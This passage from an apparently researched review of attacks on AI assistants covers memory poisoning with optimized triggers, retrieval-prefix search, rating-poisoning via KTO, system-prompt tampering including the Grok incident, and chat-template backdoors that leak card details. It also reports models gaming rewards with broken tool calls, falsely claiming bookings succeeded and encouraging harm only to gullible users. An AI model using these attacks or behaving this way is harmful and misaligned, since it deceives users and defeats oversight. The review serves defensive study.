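The penalty is zero when x is at least a distance δ from c, and grows as x gets closer than that. Together, the penalties favour a trigger that moves any sentence into the same small region, far from normal conversation. Only requests with the trigger then land next to the planted memory.

Wang and colleagues tested this on personal, medical and financial assistants, each with 2,000 ordinary memories and one planted one. When a request contained the trigger, the assistants using Mem0 followed the false claim 91 to 95 percent of the time. With two other selective systems, the rates were 89 to 90 percent for A-Mem and 77 to 83 percent for LangMem. Removing the linking sentence reduced success on Mem0 to zero. When they removed the penalty for loose clusters instead, the personal assistant still stored 96 percent of the planted memories, but success fell to 54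 percent. Three-token triggers worked best, because the writer more often paraphrased or compressed longer ones.

The attack still succeeded in at least 90 percent of tests after 40 rounds of harmless conversation, during which the system merged, updated or forgot memories. Such routine upkeep evidently doesn't remove a planted memory that resembles an important fact.

These rates apply only to requests that contain the trigger, which seriously limits attacks on ordinary users. Marta is unlikely to type a strange three-token name. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide the name in a page or email that her assistant reads later, or choose one that suits the victim's habits. An attacker could also type the name into a workplace assistant that shares one memory among colleagues. But a supplier who wants to influence the answer to every question Marta asks about card readers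 would do better with a memory that matches the subject, as in the work of Pulipaka and colleagues.

In a test on Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant with long-term memory, the success of a poisoning attack depended heavily on which model wrote the memories. Wang and colleagues presented a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference, then asked about it in a new session. The attack succeeded every time with three of the seven models, 71 percent of the time with GPT-5.4 and 12 percent with Claude Opus 4.6. In an earlier test, where a separate system wrote the memories and Claude only answered from them, the success rate was 88 percent. Claude therefore usually refused to store the planted text, but usually followed it once it was in memory.

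### The geometry of the embeddings

Wang and colleagues checked that their trigger works as designed by embedding 2,000 ordinary records with and without it. In a two-dimensional plot, the ordinary records spread over a wide region, while those with the trigger formed a compact cluster away from them. Cosine similarities computed in the full embedding space were also high among records with the trigger and much lower between those records and ordinary ones, so the gap was not just an effect of the plot discarding most of the dimensions.

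They also looked at why the attack carries over better to some embedding models than to others. They optimized triggers on one model and tested them on another, using eight models in total, because an attacker may not know which model an assistant uses. They then measured each model's anisotropy, the tendency of its embeddings to crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions, by computing the similarity between texts in 5,000 random pairs. In models such as ANCE and E5, even unrelated texts scored high, and these models tended to be easier to attack. Triggers carried over least well to aMPNet, which spreads its embeddings more evenly.

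Wang and colleagues suggest that in a crowded embedding space a few texts can become similar to many others, which makes a compact cluster easier to build. This is plausible, but eight models are a small sample, and they differ in training data and size as well as geometry. Establishing the cause would require changing the anisotropy of a single model and repeating the attack.

### Crowding out good memories

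Some attackers may only want to make an assistant unreliable. Piehl and colleagues studied this with two kinds of planted memory. For the first, the attacker has seen past conversations and writes corrupted versions of the assistant's stored memories, for example by denying a fact or ordering the assistant not to discuss it. For the second, the attacker knows a question in advance and plants one or two memories that repeat it with a false answer. Piehl and colleagues describe the attacker as having no access to memory contents, but the first kind requires knowing much of what the assistant has stored.

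The experiments measured the damage with F1, which scores the word overlap between the assistant's answer and the correct one. With Mem0 and Llama 3.2, a small three-billion-parameter model, memories denying that any information existed cut the average F1 by 73 percent. Combining two kinds of corrupted memory cut it by 88 percent. On A-Mem, the same denials cut it by only 14 percent, and with a larger model, GPT-oss, by 4 percent. Planting one false answer per question had a more consistent effect, cutting F1 by 40 to 52 percent across three models and both memory systems.

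F1 on Mem0 still fell by 38 percent when the planted memories were meaningless copies of real ones with the words shuffled. A shuffled sentence contains no claim the model could mistake for a fact, so much of the harm probably comes from useless entries taking up places in the top ten retrieved memories. If every real memory has a shuffled copy with nearly the same embedding, the copies can fill about half of those places.

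When Mem0 retrieved ten memories per question (k = 10), it returned at least one planted memory for 98 percent or more of the questions in every attack that Piehl and colleagues checked. This confirms that similarity search readily selects near-copies, but it doesn't show that an outsider could plant so many of them in Marta's assistant. The Llama system also scored poorly even without poisoning, with an overall F1 of 23.6 out of 100, and a stronger model might cope better with bad memories.

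### When easier retrieval makes storage harder

Wording planted text so that it ranks well in retrieval can make the assistant less likely to save it. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, measured this conflict for four earlier attacks on four memory systems. Rewording the text for retrieval reduced the share stored from 59.4 to 47.3 percent. The memory system's own rewriting then undid some of the retrieval benefit. Retrieval succeeded 93.1 percent of the time when the researchers put the attacker's text into memory unchanged, but 77.9 percent of the time after the system had processed it.

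The supplier's improved sentence could fail in the same way. Extra words about shops and card readers make it more similar to Marta's question, but they may obscure the claim about the supplier, or the writer may cut them. A score computed before storage, as in the formula for average similarity, can therefore overestimate how well the sentence will work.

Zang and colleagues built an attack called PIPEPOISON that tests the whole route from page to answer. The attacker runs a copy of a memory system on their own computer and gives each draft a score between 0 and 1 for how well it survives writing (w), whether it is retrieved (r) and how far it changes the response (u). Three losses identify the step to repair:

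- writing: 1 − w
- retrieval: w × (1 − r)
- use: w × r × (1 − u)

If a draft has w = 0.8 and r = 0, the losses are 0.2, 0.8 and 0, so the attacker works on retrieval and does not change the other drafting instructions. The later losses stay small until the earlier steps work, which keeps the attacker from improving the effect of a memory that is never retrieved.

In tests on three agent frameworks combined with four memory systems, each holding 1,000 ordinary memories, PIPEPOISON produced the attacker's intended behaviour in 73.4 percent of cases on average, compared with 0.35 percent without the planted text. The 73.4 percent figure covers every step from storage to use. The planted text survived storage in 76.1 percent of cases, and about 96 percent of the stored memories then worked, so nearly all the failures occurred at storage.

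Zang and colleagues also ran rival attacks on the same systems. With Mem0, PIPEPOISON succeeded in 73 to 75 percent of cases, the attack by Pulipaka and colleagues in 31 to 39 percent, and ER-MIA in 23 to 26 percent. The comparison is unfair to ER-MIA, which its designers built to degrade answers rather than steer them. For the Pulipaka attack, Zang and colleagues found that 34 to 43 percent of the memories were stored when using GPT-5.4, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues had reported 61.5 to 80.4 percent for the same model with a separate memory manager. The two teams used different tasks and delivered the text in different ways, so a success rate measured in one setup may not hold in another.

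### Retrieval from email and documents

Marta's assistant also searches her email, where senders can place text that no memory writer rewrites. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, January 2026) tested planted text in 11 document collections with eight embedding models. Text containing only the attacker's instructions was never retrieved for ordinary questions. This is consistent with the 90 percent that Pulipaka and colleagues found for related questions. Their planted memories were about the subject of the question and competed with a few dozen others, while instructions to run a program resemble no ordinary question and may compete with millions of documents.

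Chang and colleagues got planted text retrieved by adding a prefix whose only purpose was to raise its similarity score. They generated random token sequences, scored them through the embedding provider's public interface, and sampled the next batch with a bias toward tokens from the best ones. With a prefix of as few as ten tokens, a single planted item reached the top five results nearly every time. The search cost as little as $0.21 per question on OpenAI's embedding models. In one test, a single poisoned email led GPT-4o, now an old model, to leak keys to remote computers in more than 80 percent of trials.

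The attacker computes the prefix for one question and one embedding model. Covering a hundred phrasings might cost only $21, but each would need its own prefix. The search picks tokens by score alone, so the prefix may not read as normal language. That matters little in a mailbox, which keeps every word. In a selective memory system, the memory writer would probably remove such a prefix, just as it removed AgentPoison's triggers.

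### Comparing the attacks

The four newer attacks measure different things, so their success rates don't form a ranking:

| Study | What the attacker needs | Main result | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | One item in the store, the user's question, and paid access to the embedding model | Nearly 100% retrieved | Works for eight embedding models, with a prefix computed for each question |
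| Piehl and colleagues | Ability to add memories, plus past conversations or the question | F1 falls by 40–52% with one false answer per question | Similar on two memory systems for known questions, very uneven otherwise |
| Wang and colleagues | A way to get one statement into memory, and a later request containing the trigger | 77–95% of such requests follow the false claim | Good across many pairs of embedding models, weaker on aMPNet |
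| Zang and colleagues | A page the assistant reads, and the general subject of later questions | 73.4% success over the whole chain | 66–69% on partly unfamiliar systems |

PIPEPOISON most closely matches the threat an ordinary user faces. The attacker never contacts the victim's assistant, doesn't know the exact question and doesn't need it to contain a special word. The results on unfamiliar systems matter most, since someone who publishes a web page can't know which assistants will read it. Zang and colleagues optimized the text on three combinations of agent and memory system, then tested it on others. The attack succeeded 71 to 72 percent of the time on the original three, only slightly more often than on systems that differed in part. Its success rate on entirely unfamiliar systems was 16 percentage points higher than that of the strongest rival attack.

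All of these tests skip the hardest part of a real attack, which is getting the text in front of the assistant. In the PIPEPOISON tests, a tool always returned the planted text to the agent as one of three items. A supplier would first have to get Marta's assistant to open the page containing the planted text.

### Learned user vectors and adapters

All five studies test attacks that plant text. Personalization can also be stored as a user vector (a list of numbers learned from one person's behaviour) or a per-user adapter (a small set of extra model weights trained on that person's data). To bias either one, an attacker would have to influence the chats, choices or ratings the system learns from, rather than reword a sentence that gets embedded.

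Retrieval would also offer less protection. A planted memory about card readers stays out of most of Marta's conversations because it scores low against her other questions, but a vector or adapter typically affects every answer. It also contains no sentence that she could find and delete. None of the five studies tested this kind of attack, and their success rates don't apply to it because those rates depend on how an assistant stores and selects text.

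## Experiments that exploit user feedback

A user's rating can change the model that answers everyone, whereas a planted memory biases only one person's assistant. The rater controls only a prompt and a rating, and companies have generally treated this as low risk, partly because they expect thousands of honest ratings to outweigh a few dishonest ones.

### From a rating to a changed model

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how ChatGPT collected feedback in May 2023. Users could give a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and add a comment. If they asked for a second response, they could mark it as better, worse or the same. OpenAI used feedback on factual errors, together with other comparisons, to train reward models for GPT-4. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and the developer trains the assistant to give answers that score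 well.

Other methods skip the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only single answers marked good or bad, which suits thumbs. The main study of poisoned ratings, by Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, used KTO. Training tries to make this loss as small as possible:

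loss = average of 1 − σ(f × β × [r(x, y) − z(x)])

r(x, y) = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and f is the feedback, +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training answers x with y, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for a copy frozen before training. So r is positive when training has made the answer more likely. z(x) measures how far the model's answers to that prompt have moved overall from the copy's. β, which the study set at 0.1, controls how strongly the loss reacts, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1.

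Before training, r and z are both zero and the loss is 0.5. If training makes an upvoted answer ten times as likely (and z stays near zero), the loss on it falls to 0.44. The same change in a downvoted answer raises the loss to 0.56. Training therefore makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely. The formula does not include whether the answer is true or who rated it.

A rating can also adapt answers for one user only. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) contrasts a reward function shared by all users with a personal one that also depends on the comparisons that user has made. If one person likes formal answers and another likes casual ones, the shared function averages their preferences and satisfies neither person.

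With a shared model, the supplier of card readers can open an account and rate answers himself. This affects the answers Marta gets, but everyone else's ratings dilute his. With a personal model, other users' ratings don't dilute the effect, but the model learns from Marta's ratings, which he can't enter for her.

### One user and two hundred ratings

Hillel and colleagues tested the shared case. Their attacker is an ordinary user who can't write the model's answers or edit the training data. One of the false claims in their experiments is about an invented animal, the "wag".

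1. The attacker writes a prompt telling the model to choose at random between two answers, one stating that wags exist and the other that they don't. A stronger version adds the plain question that other users might ask later.
2. The model gives one of the two answers.
3. The attacker rates the false answer up and the true one down.
4. The company mixes these ratings with other people's and trains the model on them.
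5. Someone later asks what a wag is, with no mention of a random choice, and the model may give the false answer.

The random choice gets around the main restriction, that users can rate only what the model produces. The attacker has nothing to upvote if the model never gives the false answer, and training has almost nothing left to increase if it always does. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the false one with probability p, the room for increase is 1 − p, and the product p × (1 − p) is largest when p is one half. Real models came fairly close to one half. GPT-5 gave the answer the attacker wanted 43 percent of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47 percent and Zephyr-7B-beta 68 percent.

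GPT-5 took part only in this step. Hillel and colleagues trained the two smaller models, which have about seven billion parameters each, and their main results are for Zephyr. The standard training set had 2,000 records, of which 200, or 10 percent, were poisoned. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public research dataset. After training, the model either chose between a true and a false answer or replied freely to an open question:

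| Target | Poisoned answers in a forced choice | Poisoned answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | Rose from 5% to 65% | Model kept to its original knowledge |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | Model kept to its original knowledge |
| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | 60% |

The 65 percent is for the stronger prompt. Without the added question, the figure was 51 percent.

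The last column matters most, because people who ask an assistant about the stock market don't usually give it two headlines to choose from. On open questions about animals and news, the attack failed even with 5,000 records, 40 percent of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 records, half of them poisoned, the model gave poisoned answers 16 percent of the time. The abstract's claim that feedback can "implant plausible but false financial news" is therefore much too strong as a description of ordinary use.

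The code result is more worrying. The attack made the model write code that switches off a check on a website's security certificate, a setting it already knew. The 60 percent in freely written code is better evidence than the 53 percent in the forced choice, which is about what guessing would give. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already does is easier than teaching it a new fact. Recommending a well-known brand of card reader might be closer to the code result than to the wag result, but they didn't test recommendations.

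The training method also made a large difference. With DPO in place of KTO, Hillel and colleagues report poisoned answers in 11 percent of forced choices and 5 percent of open ones. They call this comparable to KTO, which is hard to accept given KTO's 65 percent. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between preference and behaviour in a setting where the attacker writes the training pairs. With 10 percent of the pairs poisoned, models trained with DPO learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of those pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to what they wrote for new prompts, possibly because DPO rewards a model for ranking one answer above another, and the higher-ranked answer can still be too unlikely for the model to produce.

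General ability hardly changed. In the invented-animal tests, scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge across many subjects, stayed around 60 percent, so a company that checked only such scores would have missed the attack.

### Would the ratings survive a commercial pipeline?

Submitting two hundred ratings at one a minute would take a little over three hours. But a commercial product collects far more than 1,800 honest ratings, and the company decides which ratings to use.

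Hillel and colleagues argue that a large volume of honest ratings gives little protection, because the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share. With 100 poisoned records and 10,000 clean ones, the model still picked the false headline in 73 percent of forced choices. This is plausible because honest ratings of recipes and holiday plans don't contradict a false claim about the Federal Reserve. But 10,000 records is a small dataset, and the forced-choice test was the easier one. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which Nika and colleagues found that an attacker may need to add many poisoned preferences to mislead this kind of training.

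Filtering could weaken the attack more. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After removing data for privacy and safety reasons, Meta embeds the prompts and prunes those that are close together. It also limits each character to 3 percent of the conversations. The pruning would probably remove many of two hundred versions of one prompt, although Meta does it to reduce redundancy, not to stop attacks. The attacker could vary the wording, but only within limits, because the prompts must resemble the question that later users will ask.

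Meta also uses user ratings only indirectly in training. Its main reward comes from the preferences of trained annotators, because user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. Meta uses thumbs-up reactions to train a small model that predicts whether a user will give a thumbs-up, and those predictions help it select training examples. An attacker would have to shift the predictions to influence the main model. Hillel and colleagues skipped this stage by training directly on the rated answers.

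At Cursor, which makes a code editor, user feedback changes the model much sooner. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the company turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and can release a retrained version every five hours. Each cycle uses billions of tokens, so one account contributes very little. Cursor also tests each version for regressions before releasing it.

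Composer learned to exploit its reward without any attacker. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are hard to cheat because they are trying to get something done. That is a good argument for faults that users notice, but it doesn't cover code that runs well with a security check switched off, because a satisfied user would leave that code in place.

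Criteria for choosing a feedback signal don't always include resistance to manipulation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which trains on heart reactions, recommends signals that are plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. An attacker's hearts can meet the first two criteria as well as anyone else's.

Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. They also simulated their logs, using a script to assemble the prompts, answers and ratings. The study is good evidence that the training method can learn from hostile ratings, but weak evidence that one person could do this to ChatGPT.

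### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Honest ratings have helped make a publicly used model worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, 28 April, a process that took about a day.

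OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more cautious. The update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and data freshness, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

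OpenAI called this an early assessment. It reported no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs data, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed to the problem. Stored memories also made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

The episode shows that collecting many ratings does not always cancel out the bad ones. Averaging removes most of the error when users make unrelated mistakes, but if many users share a bias, for instance towards answers that flatter them, more ratings only give a more precise measure of that bias.

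OpenAI's final check before the release had the same weakness, because it also relied on users' reactions. The company gave the new model to a small number of users and compared the results with those for the old one. Its usual measures for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the release.

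Nobody planted these ratings, so this was not poisoning, but it does confirm that a model used by the public was trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. However, a preference shared by many users influences training much more than one account's false claim about wags.

### Models that find the easy users

A model can also learn which users are easy to please. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, received positive or negative ratings, and was trained on those ratings with KTO.

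In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk users out of the trip.

In a second setting, which resembled therapy, Williams and colleagues made only 2 percent of the users "gameable", meaning that they rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The background notes on these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harm when talking to them and behaved properly with almost everyone else. This earned the most reward because the other 98 percent disliked such encouragement. The effect persisted when the notes didn't mention gullibility.

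Such a model is hard to catch. When 2 percent of users were gameable, it scored no differently on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

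Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain cue, which in their experiment was a description of the user. They suggest that people could deliberately use ratings to train behaviour that appears only with their own profile, stored for example in an assistant's memory. An attacker might also rate answers from an account whose memories resemble those of the intended victims, but this is speculation.

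The users were language models, mostly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. Similar behaviour emerged in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to Llama. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with real users. The GPT-4o update is consistent with the milder result that ratings can favour agreement, but OpenAI did not report that the model singled out vulnerable people.

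### Personal preference models

A personal preference model has far less data to learn from, so each rating should have more influence. If Marta has compared 20 pairs of answers, two misleading comparisons make up 10 percent of her history, the same share as in the standard attack by Hillel and colleagues.

*Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests how fragile learning from a few signals can be, although it involved no attacker. A small model helped simulated shoppers and trained each night on the attempts it judged successful. Some shoppers gave up politely, thanking the model warmly for its effort before leaving. In three of five runs, the model mistook one to three of these farewells for success on the first night. Exam scores in those runs fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered, and almost everything the model learned afterwards came from failed attempts. The other two runs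 reached 55 and 57. With only five runs, the evidence is limited.

There seems to be no published attack on an assistant's personal preference model. The nearest case, *The Like Trap* (2026), attacks social media recommendation systems that choose new posts by their similarity to those a user has liked. Language models play the users. The attacker plants 200 posts in five stages. Posts from the first two stages collected likes in the first 100 rounds. Those likes shifted the recommendations toward the final-stage posts, which appeared mainly after that point. The attacker doesn't like posts on the victim's behalf and controls only some of the posts the victim can like.

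The supplier can't rate answers on Marta's behalf, but he could try something similar by publishing pages that lead her assistant to give answers she will like and that also mention his products. The ratings would be her own, unlike a false preference planted in memory. It is unclear how well this would work, because an assistant writes its own answers, whereas a recommender shows the attacker's posts unchanged.

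Sharing data between users could make the supplier's attack easier. *PerSPL* (2026) notes that people provide only short rating histories, and that existing personal reward models compensate by sharing information across users. PerSPL also learns from a common pool of unrated responses. If ratings from the supplier's own account shape what the system assumes about people like Marta, he no longer needs access to her account, and new users with few ratings would be the most vulnerable.

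Some personal models may capture little about individual users. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separated a preference shared by the whole population from individual differences in two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. Accounting for the individual differences did not reliably improve predictions. This could reflect limits of the method or the data, since people do differ in what they like. The paper also warns that someone could poison a dataset so that it appears to contain individual preferences, leading a company to build personalization that doesn't serve its users.

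### Detecting dishonest ratings

Most methods for finding dishonest raters rely on their disagreement with other raters. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is from several people's labels on the same comparisons, then gives consistent labels more weight in training. This suits paid annotation, but in a chat product usually only one person sees a given answer, so there are no other ratings of it to compare with an attacker's.

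Community Notes, the system on X in which users rate one another's fact-checks, has the overlap between raters that chat products lack. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) corrupted 1,000 of 172,780 raters who had each made at least 50 ratings. One third of the corrupted raters voted by ideology, one third voted at random, and one third always voted "helpful". The method separated honest from corrupted raters with an AUC of 0.960, meaning that a randomly chosen honest rater would score above a randomly chosen corrupted one 96 percent of the time. But the corrupted raters acted independently and rather crudely. An attacker who rated 200 answers dishonestly and thousands honestly would be harder to spot.

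Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, first compare the distribution of ratings in each context with a reference distribution and subtract the difference that chance alone would produce. They then check which accounts took part, and evidence accumulates against accounts that repeatedly appear in distorted contexts. An AI company could detect a burst of unusual ratings about wags by treating each subject as a context. The subjects would have to be narrow enough, because 200 votes would go unnoticed in a category as broad as animals.

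Another approach is to remove raters' incentive to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. A weaker version allows a small gain, ε. The analysis assumes the raters represent the population the model is meant to serve, and an attacker who opens a hundred accounts would undermine that assumption.

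Companies could also ask a language model to judge whether each rating makes sense. This might well catch praise for an invented animal. But *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports that when a model fixed a problem only because a user had pointed it out, such judges often preferred the uncorrected answer. A strict filter could therefore discard the feedback the company most needs.

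False alarms are also a problem for systems that look for coordination. *CoSimRec* (2026) simulated coordinated content in recommender systems and found that penalizing synchronized activity reduced the spread of that content more than diversifying recommendations did. However, the simulation assumed that the system could identify such activity without error. Fans, protesters and people responding to an emergency also act at the same time, so the paper recommends using these signals to slow or review activity instead of suppressing it automatically. The same caution applies to assistants, since thousands of users may give a thumbs-down on the same day because an update has made the answers worse.

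## Experiments that alter system prompts and prompt templates

A line added to the prompt template reaches the model with every request because the software sends it automatically. By contrast, a dishonest rating can bias an answer only if it passes filtering and still has an effect after training, and a planted memory has to be stored and retrieved.

### What a template contains

When Marta asks which card reader to buy, the assistant's software fills in something like a form. The order varies between products, but one common layout is:

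1. the operator's instructions, for example on tone and on requests to refuse
2. Marta's custom instructions
3. stored memories about her
4. retrieved emails or files, and the conversation so far
5. her question

The operator's instructions are usually called the system prompt, though some products also put custom instructions and memories in it. Developers train models to give the system prompt more authority than what a user types.

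Suppose someone adds a sentence to the operator's instructions telling the assistant to favour one brand of card reader. A planted memory has to pass three steps to bias an answer, but the added sentence has to pass only the last. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success, the memory biases about half of the relevant answers and the sentence biases 80 percent. The sentence also reaches every user, so if 10,000 people each ask one question about card readers, 8,000 get a biased answer.

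The sentence doesn't have to overcome the model's safety training either, because recommending a card reader is an ordinary request. Brodt and colleagues point out that attackers need a jailbreak, a way around that training, only when they want something the model would normally refuse.

### System Prompt Poisoning

In *System Prompt Poisoning*, Guo and Cai (2025) assume the attacker can already edit the system prompt, and measure how badly the model then answers ordinary questions. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 93.2 to 0.8 percent. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 76.4 to 37.4 percent, while GPT-3.5's barely changed.

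The Gemini result shows how strongly a system prompt can affect an assistant's answers, but a real attacker would hardly want that outcome, because users would soon abandon an assistant that got 99 of every 100 problems wrong. An attacker selling card readers, for example, needs the assistant to be right about nearly everything else.

In another of Guo and Cai's examples, a model scores messages by how positive they are. The attacker adds scored messages to the system prompt as examples, with low scores for those about sunny days or Fridays. The model then gives low scores to new messages on the same subjects, without any explicit instruction to do so. Within a session, the bias also spreads to related messages, perhaps because the model's earlier scores stay in the conversation and act as further examples.

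This works because language models infer rules from examples as well as from instructions. A reviewer searching the prompt for suspicious instructions would find only a few odd scores. Examples that rate three-year contracts highly might bias advice to Marta in the same way, though this extrapolates from results on sentiment scores.

The poisoning still worked after 500 turns of conversation. This is not very surprising, since the software resends the system prompt with each turn. Earlier conversation weakened the effect slightly.

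Guo and Cai measured only whether the model acts on the planted text, not the chance of getting that text into the prompt, so their figures correspond to the adversarial usage rate for memories. The evidence on prompts is thinner than the evidence on memory for this reason, and also because the models tested are older. Pulipaka and colleagues tested planted memories on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas the prompt experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are all several generations old. How much the accuracy losses matter in practice depends on who can edit a system prompt, and the most obvious people are the operator's own employees.

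### The change to Grok's prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the prompt of the bot that answers posts on X as Grok, xAI's AI assistant. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called it unauthorized in a statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

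Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. It spread this false information for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted the person who changed Grok's prompt had circumvented its review process. The company promised further checks on its employees and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub.

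Unlike the laboratory experiments, the Grok incident is a real case, described first-hand by xAI. But outsiders can't check xAI's account of who made the change or why. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company didn't say what happened to the people involved.

Users noticed the change quickly because Grok brought up South Africa when they had asked about something else. If the edit had affected only questions about South Africa, most conversations would have stayed normal and fewer people would have had reason to post screenshots. Publishing the prompt helps people detect such narrow changes only if the published text matches the text in use, and an unauthorized edit might not appear in the published version.

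Operators can also lose control of a prompt when no employee has tampered with it. Some software rewrites system prompts automatically and uses ratings or other scores to choose between versions. Dishonest feedback could change the prompt within a few rounds of rewriting, without any model training.

### Chat templates inside model files

Anyone can download an open-weight model and build an assistant on it. The download includes a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the format the model learned in training. The template marks which text belongs to the system prompt, the user and the assistant. Developers generally expect it to handle only formatting.

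Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered this program and left the model itself unchanged. If m is the conversation and T is the original template, the altered template T' works like this:

T'(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ

T'(m) = T(m), otherwise

Here τ is a trigger phrase and π is the attacker's instruction, which comes before the operator's. Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as it would from the clean template, so a developer who tests the model sees nothing wrong.

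The attacker publishes a modified copy of a popular model and waits for developers to download it, without needing access to their systems. Companies that release open-weight models often leave volunteers to repackage them in compact files, so developers are used to downloading from strangers. In April 2026, Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, had more than 1.8 million files in the format that Fogel and colleagues studied. This figure indicates the opportunity for attacks but doesn't show how many have occurred.

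Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models on 500 factual questions in each of four conditions: a clean or an altered template, with or without the trigger. Average accuracy was 90 percent with the clean template and no trigger, and 15 percent with both the altered template and the trigger. Either one alone changed accuracy by less than two points on average. The false answers were plausible. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a model with the altered template answered medicine instead of the priesthood.

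Another version of the template made the model add the attacker's web address as a reference. When the address was visible, the model added it in an average of 90 percent of triggered requests. The address never appeared in the other three conditions. A supplier of card readers would find this version more useful than one that produces wrong answers about Tesla.

The triggers were phrases people already use, such as a polite request for precision or references. This removes the main obstacle Wang and colleagues faced with planted memories, which needed a strange name as the trigger. A template only has to check whether the user's message contains certain words.

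The attack also worked on agents, though less consistently. On AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks, it succeeded 61 and 69 percent of the time with two models and 19 percent with Qwen3-8B. When it failed on Qwen, this was usually because the model's reasoning covered only the user's task or reached the output limit before finishing, not because the model refused. In a separate shopping test, an agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered runs, then completed the purchase normally.

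Models that followed instructions more faithfully tended to be easier to exploit, although Fogel and colleagues don't claim to have established the cause. This tendency might explain why GPT-3.5 held up well in Guo and Cai's test. An older model also solves fewer mathematics problems to begin with, so it has less accuracy to lose.

*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack, in which the chat template inserts a hidden instruction into the system prompt of a model that classifies text. Two teams have found the same weakness, but neither observed criminals using it. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face themselves, recorded that the site's security scan raised no warning on one of them, and then took them all down. Some of the team work for Pillar Security, a security company with a commercial interest in the problem.

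Marta could encounter this attack in a small company's shopping assistant if the developers had downloaded the model from a stranger. She would not encounter it in ChatGPT or Gemini, because their operators run their own models.

### Shared prompts

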